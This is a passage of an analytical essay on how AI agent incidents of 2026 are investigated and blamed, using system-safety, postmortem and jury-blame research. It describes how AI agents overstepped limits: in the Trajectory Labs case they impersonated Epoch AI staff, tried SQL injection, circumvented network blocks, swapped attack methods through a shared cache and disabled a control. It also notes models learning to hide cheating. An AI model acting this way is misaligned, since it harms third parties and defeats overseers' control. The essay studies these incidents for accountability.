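Dekker's worry about who draws the line is especially relevant to AI because the developer usually owns the model, writes the instructions, holds the logs and announces how the behavior is classified. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its first explanation, but readers of the July account had no independent way to correct it. Socket complains that OpenAI's announcement of Astra left out the independent findings that conflicted with its picture of a better-behaved model, although the accompanying system card described them. AISI was in a somewhat similar position, since it was classifying the results of a test it had designed. It acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behavior and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review.

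Outsiders can check some of the work. The federal guidance recommends independent auditors, human verification of the key facts, and cross-checks by models from a different family than the one under investigation. The Mitiga executive adds that the victim's own systems keep logs that the agent did not write, and advises treating the agent's account of itself as a claim. Such logs can show what an agent did and in what order, but not whether it would have stopped if given a clear instruction. Testing that requires rerunning the model, which investigators can do only if they have access to it. AISI could compare Astra with Sol because OpenAI gave it access. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from an internal research model, which nobody outside OpenAI can rerun without the company's permission.

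## Explaining the agent's behavior by the system around it

A developer who learns that an agent knowingly crossed a limit knows what to retrain, but not how the agent came to be in a position to do harm. For comparison, in May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. That may well be true, but it gives engineers little to fix. The NTSB acknowledged errors by both drivers. It also found two problems that engineers could act on: the car's design let a driver stop paying attention for long stretches, and the automation could not have identified a truck crossing its path.

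*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the crash to illustrate system safety, a school of engineering that has studied software-controlled machinery for decades. The field's central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions, so perfecting the parts is not enough to secure it. Dobbe builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, who pioneered the field. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson wrote that blame is the enemy of safety, and that investigators should try to understand how the whole system contributed to the loss. Her principle applies to blaming things as well as people.

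Leveson also argues that an operator's error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so anyone who wants fewer errors must change that environment. Dobbe applies this lesson to the people who operate AI systems, but AI agents now do much of what operators do. Investigators can stop at "the model misbehaved" as early as they once stopped at "pilot error." On the system-safety view, they should go on to explain the agent's act. Just as the explanation of a pilot's error might include the cockpit layout, the roster and the training, the explanation of an agent's act includes the prompt, the tools, the training and the people who chose them. Unlike an airline with its pilots, a developer makes its agents, so even an agent's temperament is partly built by people.

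*Unsafe at any AUC*, a July 2026 paper by Kroll, Smart and colleagues, develops this view at length. Its title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless driving. AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy. The paper argues that AI developers rely on such scores, and on filters and alignment training, as if combining good components made a system safe. Boeing reasoned this way about the 737 MAX-8. It argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots were not told about, and fatal accidents followed. Similarly, a model that behaved well in its developer's tests may not be safe once a customer gives it different tools and instructions.

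Kroll and colleagues also explain why a company cannot simply install a safety culture. They recommend practical measures, including senior safety posts, self-criticism after near misses and rewards for "curmudgeons", colleagues who habitually find fault with plans. But they consider it a hazard when staff treat risk management as an end in itself, and they regard safety as work that is never finished. A company could review every agent incident and still learn little if its schedule left no time to act on the findings.

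### Three domains of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) comes closer to a working method than principles of this kind, which do not specify which records an investigator should ask for. It borrows from human-factors research, particularly a scheme that aviation investigators use to trace an accident through four levels: the organization, its supervision, the conditions in which people were working, and the unsafe act itself. For AI agents, the paper proposes three domains of causes.

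| Domain | What it covers | Records that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing system prompt, scaffolding | Documentation of the system; access to the system itself |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available to the agent | Prompts and web pages in the activity log; details of each tool |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act | The activity log, including the reasoning trace |

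System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so a single factor can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and the model began to flatter users. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the flattery in combination. An investigator who saw only the flattering conversations could not have identified those changes. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that assembles what the model reads and passes its outputs to tools) are also system factors.

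Contextual factors vary between jobs. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that looks up a shopper's order history before giving advice. If the order database limits how many requests it answers, the agent sometimes gets nothing back and offers generic advice instead. A manager who read only the advice might take it for carelessness, but the tool's log would show the refused request.

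Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm. They occur when an agent misses a fact, misreads a request, chooses badly or carries out a good choice badly. Ezell and colleagues treat these errors as effects of the other two domains, so the domains form a causal chain. Suppose a programming agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding shows it only some of the error messages. The agent's failure to observe the rest is a cognitive error, but the scaffolding caused it, so retraining the model to read more carefully would not help.

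The domains also help assign repairs to the people who can make them. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger, the developer can improve how the system screens its inputs, and the deployer can block sites known to carry such text. Some causes belong in two domains, and Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever label leads to a useful fix.

Much of the necessary evidence is private. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain reasoning traces or browser histories, because companies contribute voluntarily and the material is sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. This separation makes sense because nobody can tell on the day of an incident which log entries will matter, and a short public report cannot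 hold them all.

According to Dobbe, Leveson argues that investigators who look for a sequence of causal events tend to find technical faults and operator errors, and to overlook the systemic conditions behind them. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the framework, although it uses the word "chain", because its links are lasting conditions, such as a training method or a tool's permissions. But the aviation scheme has a level for the organization, and none of the framework's three domains is devoted to it, so an investigator could complete all three without asking who approved the work.

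### An impossible task and a live website

Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI progress. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents run by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff. Epoch AI states that the agents accessed no private data.

Trajectory Labs was not testing hacking skills. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, it wanted to know whether agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would take unauthorized actions when faced with an impossible task, even with the model's built-in protections switched on. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist, ten of them according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the instructions repeatedly ordered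 the agents never to give up and never to stop. The test then ran as follows:

- On October 20, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live site for administrator credentials and for logs of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch AI noticed, and opened a "hotline" through which agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some under the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch AI had planted. They also tried SQL injection, an attack that slips commands to a website's database.
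- Trajectory Labs found the activity when it reread the agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organizations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site.
- On October 23, some agents recognized the copy, worked out the real site's network address and connected to it directly. Trajectory Labs blocked the address and an agent found another. When the company then barred all direct connections, an agent fetched the site's public pages through an outside web-reading service.
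- From October 26, Epoch AI took part in further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. They made more than 65,000 further requests to the decoy.
- On November 2, Trajectory Labs suspended its testing.

Some details are uncertain. Punto Informatico reports 80 agents. Epoch AI has not verified which model the agents used and relies on Trajectory Labs for the name. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* credits a BleepingComputer article of November 16 that drew on both organizations' published accounts. The other press reports closely resemble AndreyEx's and may share that source, so their agreement does little to confirm the numbers.

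An investigator who looked only at the agents' conduct would conclude that they had attacked a website and lied about who they were. That is accurate, but it explains the accident poorly. Trajectory Labs had set up the experiment to find out whether agents would do such things, so their conduct was a result of the experiment. The accident was that the experiment reached an outside organization that had not agreed to it.

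The context explains much more. The task had no solution, and the order never to stop ruled out the ordinary response of reporting that the answers could not be found. The agents also had access to the live internet, and the task involved a real organization's benchmark, so any search for the answers was likely to lead to that organization's site. They turned a shared cache of software packages into a message board where they traded methods of attack, so other agents' conduct became part of the context for each agent that read it. To establish this, an investigator would need the complete prompt, a list of the tools and what each one could reach, and the contents of the cache. The prompt would also show whether anyone had told the agents that the site was off limits. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports only that Trajectory Labs says it never asked them to break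 in or impersonate anyone.

The system factors involve two companies. Trajectory Labs could explain its scaffolding, including whether anything would have halted a run that started attacking a third party. Only Google could explain why the model's built-in protections did not prevent the attacks, or whether training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks almost regardless of the consequences. Without Google's records, the explanation based on training is only a hypothesis. Either company might be the one to explain the order never to stop, depending on whether it was in the standing system prompt or in the particular task.

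Agents that did similar things may have made different cognitive errors. An agent that believed the ten problems existed had misunderstood its situation, and perhaps thought the answers were just behind a login page. An agent that recognized the local copy on October 23 had understood its situation correctly, so its failure was in what it decided to do next. Better information might have helped the first agent, but the second already had the relevant fact. Investigators might be able to tell the two apart from their reasoning traces, but not from the logs of requests to Epoch AI's server.

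Trajectory Labs has admitted that it did not ask Epoch AI's permission beforehand and that it used too few safeguards. Even a complete account of all three domains would not explain these failures, because they were decisions or oversights by people planning an experiment rather than effects of a training method, tool or reasoning step. Explaining them would mean asking who reviewed the plan and whether anyone could have refused it. The organizational questions that Kroll and colleagues raise help explain what the framework does not. Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation even for evaluations that do not directly concern cybersecurity, which suggests that it had not thought of this test as one that could turn into an attack.

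Dobbe describes a way to examine that kind of assumption. Whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to affect the process, feedback about its current state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when the model does not match the process. Trajectory Labs had a way to affect the process, since it could change the network and end the tests. Its feedback came too late, because it learned of the first attack from transcripts, while Epoch AI was watching the traffic arrive at more than three requests a second. Trajectory Labs' model of the agents was also wrong, because it expected a redirected web address to contain agents that it had ordered never to stop.

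### What postmortems add

The blameless postmortems that software engineers write after an outage supply some of what the framework lacks. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers whose actions contributed to an accident describe in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed.

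Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) includes an example postmortem with entries for the impact, root causes, trigger, detection and resolution, a timeline, and a list of repairs, each with an owner. It also has a heading for where the team got lucky. Naming owners and recording luck would improve an investigation of an AI agent. In the Epoch AI case, the team would have to record that the target happened to notice the traffic, and that a less watchful organization might not have. Someone at Trajectory Labs would also have to take charge of a rule about asking permission. A causal framework can identify the lack of such a rule, but it doesn't assign anyone to fix it.

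The template has no obvious place for a decision by the software. In Google's example, a surge of traffic sets off a hidden bug in a search service. The bug is a root cause and the surge is the trigger, and neither involved a choice. But the agent that recognized the copy of Epoch AI's site chose to look for the original. If the team enters that choice as a trigger, it treats the choice like a surge in traffic, and if it enters the choice as the root cause, the inquiry is likely to stop there. The timeline can record what the agent did, but not what else it could have done.

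A separate entry would solve most of this. It could state which limits the agent had noticed, which permitted options it had (including giving up), what it did instead, and how often the same model does this when investigators rerun the situation. Allspaw's questions about expectations and assumptions are a good start, but investigators would have to answer them using experiments as well as the agent's own text.

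That caution is necessary because postmortems rely on good faith. Google's engineers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, and Kroll and colleagues recommend much the same assumption about people who run complex systems. That is sensible for a colleague who wanted the service to stay up. In July Anthropic extended similar trust to its models' stated beliefs, but its own experiments later gave it reason to doubt them. An investigator can assume good faith from the engineers and still treat a model's stated reasons as a hypothesis.

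### When the component looks for gaps

The most serious objection to the system-safety view is that its methods developed around parts, such as valves, that do not try to get past barriers. The agents in the Epoch AI case responded to each new restriction by trying something else, so critics can argue that investigators need to study an agent's dispositions in their own right, and not just as an effect of its surroundings.

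Suppose, using invented numbers, that three barriers stand between an agent and a live website, and each stops nine attempts in ten. If an attempt must get past all three at once, and the barriers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If the agent can instead work on one barrier at a time and keep its progress, it needs about ten attempts per barrier on average, or 30 in all. If it then posts its method on a shared message board, the next agent may need only one attempt. An engineer who assumed that failures were random would underestimate the risk by a large factor. Kroll and colleagues already reject accident models that assume random failure, on the grounds that risk depends on how a system is structured. Such models are even less accurate when an agent actively tests that structure.

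Context also cannot explain why agents in the same situation behave differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a simulation in which a fictional target turned out to share its name with a real domain. The instructions also gave the model the target's internal addresses in the simulated network. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they attacked the real domain. The shared name and the open connection made those attacks possible in every run, so to explain why only a few runs went wrong, an investigator has to look at what the model saw and did in each one, and at how strongly it tends to leave the intended path. Because the models had the internal addresses, a mix-up of names is also a weaker excuse than it first appears.

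The system view leaves some room for the agent's own behavior. Dobbe wants the people who supervise an AI system to have an accurate model of how it behaves, and Ezell and colleagues include both training and decision-making in their framework. But their term "cognitive error" does not fit some of what the agents did well. An agent that poses as an employee to obtain a password may be observing, understanding and planning very well. The framework still covers this case because it defines such errors by the agent's failure to perform the intended task, but an investigator who takes the word "error" literally may look for a lapse where there was a competent plan. Kroll and colleagues leave less room for the agent's behavior. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when such questions distract from how components interact. They are right that an agent does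 damage only through some arrangement of tools and permissions, but this does not mean that every arrangement is equally dangerous with every agent.

Investigators can study dispositions directly, and the last stage of the Trajectory Labs experiments shows a fairly safe way to do it. The company put agents in environments with no network and gave them a fake control that appeared to be blocking the connection. The agents tried to disable the control and succeeded in all three complete runs. Nobody outside was at risk because there was no website to reach, but the runs still clearly showed the agents' tendency to disable the control.

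The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was also an investigation of this kind. METR (2026) estimates that the work used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid access to the models), which it received for free. The inquiry's terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned repairs. A separate inquiry into the agent is useful, but someone has to connect its findings to the parts of the case it leaves out.

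Defenders of the system view can accept that an agent's dispositions matter and still refuse to blame the agent. When an airline finds a faulty part, it grounds the aircraft and replaces the part without blaming it. In the same way, a developer can withdraw or retrain a model that looks for gaps. The comparison shows that taking dispositions seriously doesn't require a finding of guilt, but it has several weaknesses as a guide to repair.

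An inspector can measure a part, such as a worn bolt, against its specification and find it out of tolerance without asking what it was being used for. Nobody has a comparable specification for an agent, because the persistence that sent these agents to a live website is also what customers want when a program won't compile. Whether persistence counts as a fault depends on the limits of the particular job, so someone has to interpret the agent's conduct before deciding that anything needs replacing.

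Retraining also differs from fitting a new bolt because a model can learn to pass inspection without being fixed. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others, who found that when developers penalize a model for reasoning about how to cheat, the model can learn to hide the behavior. The developer therefore has to check that the disposition is gone, not just its signs, and a test the model has already encountered in training may not reveal the difference.

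The organization that discovers the fault may be unable to repair it. Trajectory Labs could stop using Gemini 4 Argon, but only Google could retrain it. Punto Informatico reports that Google knows about the findings, but not whether the company has strengthened the model's protections.

Finally, people can replace a part to avoid investigating further. An airline that replaced the bolt after every failure without asking why the bolts kept wearing out would blame nobody and learn very little. If Google withdrew the model, the next one that Trajectory Labs tested could receive the same impossible task and the same order never to stop. Whether it reached somebody's live website would depend on the network and on whether anyone had asked permission.

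## Whether blaming the AI shifts scrutiny away from people

An organization that replaces a faulty model may stop asking how the model came to do harm. In 2026 several critics argued that a company can also avoid scrutiny when people accept that its agent went "rogue". Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, takes the word to mean that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. He saw no sign of that in the incidents OpenAI reported in September, when agents struggling with routine data collection got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. He read the evidence as showing that OpenAI had not forbidden hacking, so the agents used whatever means they had. He argues that calling them rogue lets the company avoid its duty to prevent such attacks.

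Bernard Montel, a technical executive at the security company Tenable, argues more broadly in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) that an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what its training optimized it to do, through a shortcut its developers did not foresee. He thinks the "rogue" label gives companies a scapegoat, draws their attention away from hard controls such as network isolation, and distracts regulators from enforcing liability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, treats this as a risk rather than an established effect. It adds that people who want to punish an AI, for instance by deleting a "rogue" chatbot, also overlook the humans who control it.

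The accusation depends on three factual claims, each of which could be true without the next: companies use this kind of language, the public then blames them less, and investigators or regulators then look less closely at what they did.

### Who calls the agents rogue

The critics disagree about where the word "rogue" comes from. TechRadar's introduction to the interview claims that companies have labeled their own models rogue, but it quotes none of them doing so. Homeland Security News Wire traces the word to press coverage and quotes a New York Times article about bots "going rogue and independently spearheading a cyberattack". It objects that such language makes it seem as if the companies could have done little. Higgins, too, mainly accuses journalists and commentators.

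Calling an AI "rogue" does not always excuse anyone. The law firm alert *AI Gone Rogue* argues that companies could face prosecution.

The evidence is clearer that companies use milder wording, in which the agent is still the one that acts. Higgins's example is OpenAI's statement of September 25 that agents in its research environment had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". In 53 cases the data included images that people had uploaded. The sentence leaves out who gave the agents access to those services. But OpenAI was probably not trying to disown its agents, since it called the environment "our research environment" and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on the same day about "our agents' use of internet access".

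Higgins's account of a missing rule explains some of the year's incidents, but not the Hugging Face attack or the government form that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted against instructions. He suggests that OpenAI chose not to prohibit hacking so it could see whether the agents would try it. That is possible, but the instructions would have had the same gap if OpenAI had overlooked the issue.

### How people divide blame between an AI and its maker

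*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* is the closest test of the claim about the public. It found that people hold a company less responsible for its AI's mistakes when the wording presents the AI as an agent. The wording also led less experienced participants to see the AI as more human, but experienced participants held the company less responsible too. A company could therefore benefit from the wording even when readers don't believe the software has a mind.

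Replacing verbs that make the AI sound human may not remove the effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) distinguishes two features of anthropomorphic language: a verb strongly associated with people, such as "crafting" instead of "producing", and a sentence that presents the AI as the one acting. Changing "the agent schemed its way into the database" to "the agent entered the database" removes only the first feature, because the AI is still the one acting.

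In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked whether seeing a mind in an AI moves blame away from people. In the first of three studies, 180 participants read about cases based on real events, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned about 8 percent to the AI and about 35 percent to the company. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

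That was only a correlation, so Joo varied the description of the AI in a second study, with 163 participants. Some read about a plain program and others about an AI with a name, a dog and a favorite film. This time they rated each party separately on a seven-point scale. The humanlike description raised the AI's rating from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's rating also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

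In the third study, 101 participants again had to divide 100 percent of the blame. The humanlike description raised the AI's share from 5.8 to 10.2 percent and cut the company's from 29.5 to 23.2 percent, an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The evidence is weak because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and neither result would have passed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. Even in the humanlike condition, the company received more than twice as much blame as the AI.

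The studies probably disagree in large part because they measure blame differently. If people must divide a fixed total of blame, giving more to the AI leaves less for everyone else, but if they rate each party separately, they can blame the AI more without blaming its maker less. A jury dividing fault or an editor choosing whom to put in a headline faces something like a fixed total, while the public can be angry with a machine and a company at once.

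*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used free ratings and a story much closer to the incidents of 2026. In the story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. In the first study, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. In a later study, when the user ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. People also judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same decision. A person who turned to hacking after an AI had asked for money was rated 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the original story.

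Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. Participants judged the developer highly causal, about as much as the AI, although the developer was much less directly involved in the theft. This addition barely changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user. In another version, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28. Describing the machinery in more detail can therefore shift blame away from a person, but in these studies that person was the user, not the developer.

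Participants gave the developer similar blame in two stories that just culture would treat differently. In one, the developer knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, it never ran the tests. Marx would call the first choice reckless and the second at most negligent. The stories also differed in what the user had asked for, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the developer knew, but it suggests that the public may not draw a distinction that a fair investigation of the company would need.

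### What happens when the AI cannot be at fault

Higgins and Montel want people to stop treating the AI as a culprit, and they expect the blame to return to the company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They gave 199 Americans descriptions of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as an AI system that deleted business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

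Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) had given the AI some fault in at least one. Three participants divided the fault identically in a case about a leaked manuscript, and their second answers show where the AI's share can go.

| Division of fault (percent) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
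| One participant, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The third | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. The second divided that share among the remaining parties roughly in proportion to their earlier shares, so each took a little more. The last gave the deployer less blame than before, although the deployer was the only party that had put the AI into use.

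How often blame escaped the deployer depends on how much of the AI's share one thinks the deployer should take. If the deployer should take all of it, some went to the victim or the user instead in 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI (73 percent). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the victim or the user took more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 divisions (27 percent). The study had no comparison group that repeated the exercise with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift may come from people changing their minds. Even so, the study gives little support to the hope that refusing to blame the AI will shift its share of the blame to the deployer.

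The law could settle the matter by rule. When an employee does wrong at work, courts can add the employee's share of fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court combined them into 64 percent, which was above the state's threshold for making the employer pay the full damages. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, the third participant's deployer would answer for 55 percent instead of 30. But someone would first have to record that the AI's conduct accounted for 15 percent, so under such a rule the company would benefit if the AI's share were left out.

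Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead letting a victim collect full compensation from any careless deployer or user of generative AI. That would protect the victim when the user has no money. It would help less if the jurors had shifted fault onto the victim, because the victim's own share of the fault still reduces the award.

These experiments all give participants a list of parties to consider, but news reports often don't. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people never blamed autonomous property more than they blamed its owner, but they always judged the two together. The paper raises the possibility that people will readily blame a party if it is the only one they are offered. If so, a headline that mentions only the agent could protect a company from blame more than any of these studies would predict.

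*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies, with 1,259 participants, of situations involving both a human and an AI. Participants assigned moral responsibility to the AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. The participants were individuals, and nobody has shown that a corporate safety team reasons the same way. Still, the same bias would be expected when a developer investigates its own agent, and the developer's account is usually the first that the public sees.

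### The moral crumple zone

Some accidents involving automation have drawn the opposite complaint, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

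Awad et al. (2020) studied a related question, how people divide blame between a human and a machine, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had two drivers, one in charge and one monitoring, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more.

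The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first study, with 786 participants. In the last study, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic news stories, and the gap shrank to 2.6 points. It was still statistically reliable and ran in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, but an effect this small is a weak basis for a forecast about juries.

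In the first study, participants gave a machine in charge of the car a blame rating of 68 when another machine was monitoring it, but 57 when the monitor was a human, even though the machine made the same mistake in both cases. These ratings cover the car and the company that designed it together, so the company also received less blame when the machine did. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes another experiment in which people mainly blamed the human driver, even though they recognized that the driver had been less able to avoid the crash.

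These results are compatible with those of Carro and Lagnado, whose participants blamed the AI more than the user, because their user had made only an innocent request, whereas the human in the car had a duty to intervene and failed to. In both sets of studies, participants blamed whoever seemed to have done something wrong, and a person who was supposed to be watching nearly always seems to have done something wrong.

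The standard real case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also criticized Arizona's oversight of such tests.

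By then a county prosecutor had cleared Uber of criminal liability, as Awad and colleagues note. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, the public and judicial responses gave limited attention to the organizational causes, though the official investigation had documented them in detail.

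The driver was not simply a scapegoat, since her job was to watch the road and she had a brake pedal. The case is relevant to Elish's idea because the state punished only the driver, although the no-blame investigation examined Uber thoroughly and made findings about the company. Those findings stayed on record, and a researcher later identified 24 sources of risk from the published accounts of the crash.

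The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved no equivalent of a safety driver, as the companies ran large numbers of agents without a person approving each step. The crumple zone, in which blame falls on a person who had little control, is a greater danger for businesses and employees who use somebody else's agent. Montel holds that a business which gives an agent full write access to a production database is liable for the damage. That is reasonable if the business understood the risk, but a small firm may know much less than the developer about how persistently the agent will pursue a task. Blaming a human instead of the AI still leaves open which human is responsible, and the person who is easiest to identify often had the least control.

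### How companies responded to earlier AI failures

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for patterns in the AI Incident Database, a public collection modeled on aviation's shared accident records. It then held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports about them. Its editors had begun to tag official responses from the organizations involved, covering 163 reports on 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97 percent did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators or other outsiders. Others contained replies to questions from a journalist or regulator.

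Incidents were less likely than average to have a tagged response when a single known organization had both developed and deployed the system, even though it was clear whom to hold accountable. Such cases made up about 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 percent of all incidents but 29 percent of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, including false nude images of schoolgirls, and the responses came from parents, schools, police and lawmakers.

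When companies commented indirectly, they often blamed a third party or the user. When Sports Illustrated was accused of using AI to generate articles and fake authors, its publisher pointed to an outside supplier, which had assured it that humans wrote the articles. The developer of an inaccurate tool for predicting sepsis said that its hospital customers could adjust the model. In both examples, the companies shifted responsibility to other people and organizations, not to the AI.

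The database cannot be used to estimate how common any of this is, because it depends on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, and a company may have answered its critics without anyone tagging the answer. Still, these cases are a useful baseline for 2026. In 2016, after Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, the company published a blog post promising to learn from the episode. Richards and colleagues found that none of the few official responses explained what the organization was learning or what it would do differently. Compared with those responses, the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually informative.

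One reason may be who the victims were. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organizations receive more substantial responses than individuals do. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month of one of its systems harming an organization. Hugging Face, which could detect an intrusion and announce it, was in a far stronger position than most people harmed by an AI system.

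### Where scrutiny fell in 2026

The companies' own reports described the agents' choices, but they also listed the companies' failures, including Anthropic's unmonitored logs and the warning signs that OpenAI missed. If talk of rogue agents had shifted scrutiny away from the companies, these reports should have shown it.

Officials also made demands of companies. Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, argued that developers should be liable, and the Hawley–Murphy bill in the Senate would put duties on those who build and run agents. Australia's prime minister publicly said the agent in the Medicare portal was OpenAI's, and the Philadelphia police complained about Anthropic's delay. The companies clearly drew attention, though none of this shows that anyone will penalize them.

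A critic could reply that officials would have pressed even harder if the press had used more accurate language, though this can't be tested. But the stories about agents acting on their own frightened people, and frightened voters give senators a reason to hold hearings, so a duller, more accurate headline about a misconfigured test network might have led to less scrutiny of OpenAI.

The third claim has better support if scrutiny means how deeply anyone looked, not just whether they looked. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack examined the agents in great detail, but the terms of their investigation excluded much of OpenAI's conduct. The public therefore knows roughly how many agents joined the attack, but not which managers knew beforehand that models were leaving their test environments. The critics fear this imbalance, in which investigators examine the AI more closely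 than the company.

OpenAI could produce that imbalance because it controlled the records and the terms of access. Even if the investigators had called every agent a program and every decision an output, they would still have had no mandate to ask what the managers knew. The larger reviews now under way have the same problem, because each company is investigating itself. According to an Axios report that Higgins quotes, OpenAI and Anthropic are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents involving their own models.

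### Describing an agent's choices without excusing its maker

Anthropic's two explanations of its break-ins are the best test of whether attributing choices to an agent protects the company that made it. In July, Anthropic attributed the failure mostly to the test setup, much as Montel might have, and left the models' training largely unexamined. In September, it put more weight on the models' own conduct. That made the questions for Anthropic harder, because it had to explain how it had trained models that behaved that way, and not just why a network connection had been open.

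An account that leaves out an agent's choices can hide a developer's decisions as effectively as one that discusses only those choices. If investigators assume the agent merely did what software does, they have no reason to ask why this model attacked when another held back. A model's dispositions are also a product of engineering, though Montel considers debates about alignment a distraction from engineering.

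Blaming a person can also be a convenient way to end an inquiry. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the example of Boeing, which dismissed its chief executive after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The quality problems persisted, and in 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. The article recommends that organizations work out together how an accident happened, but it acknowledges that this can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held responsible, especially when leaders control the account of what happened.

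A better way to check a company's account is to see whether it also covers the decisions that made the agent's act possible. OpenAI's statement about the leaked data would have passed if it had said something like "We gave our agents access to outside services, they sent data there that they should not have, and we did not stop them." It is accurate to make the agents the subject of one clause, since they did send the data. An investigator could use the other two clauses to work out which people to interview.

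## Whether sparing an AI from penalty makes its reports more honest

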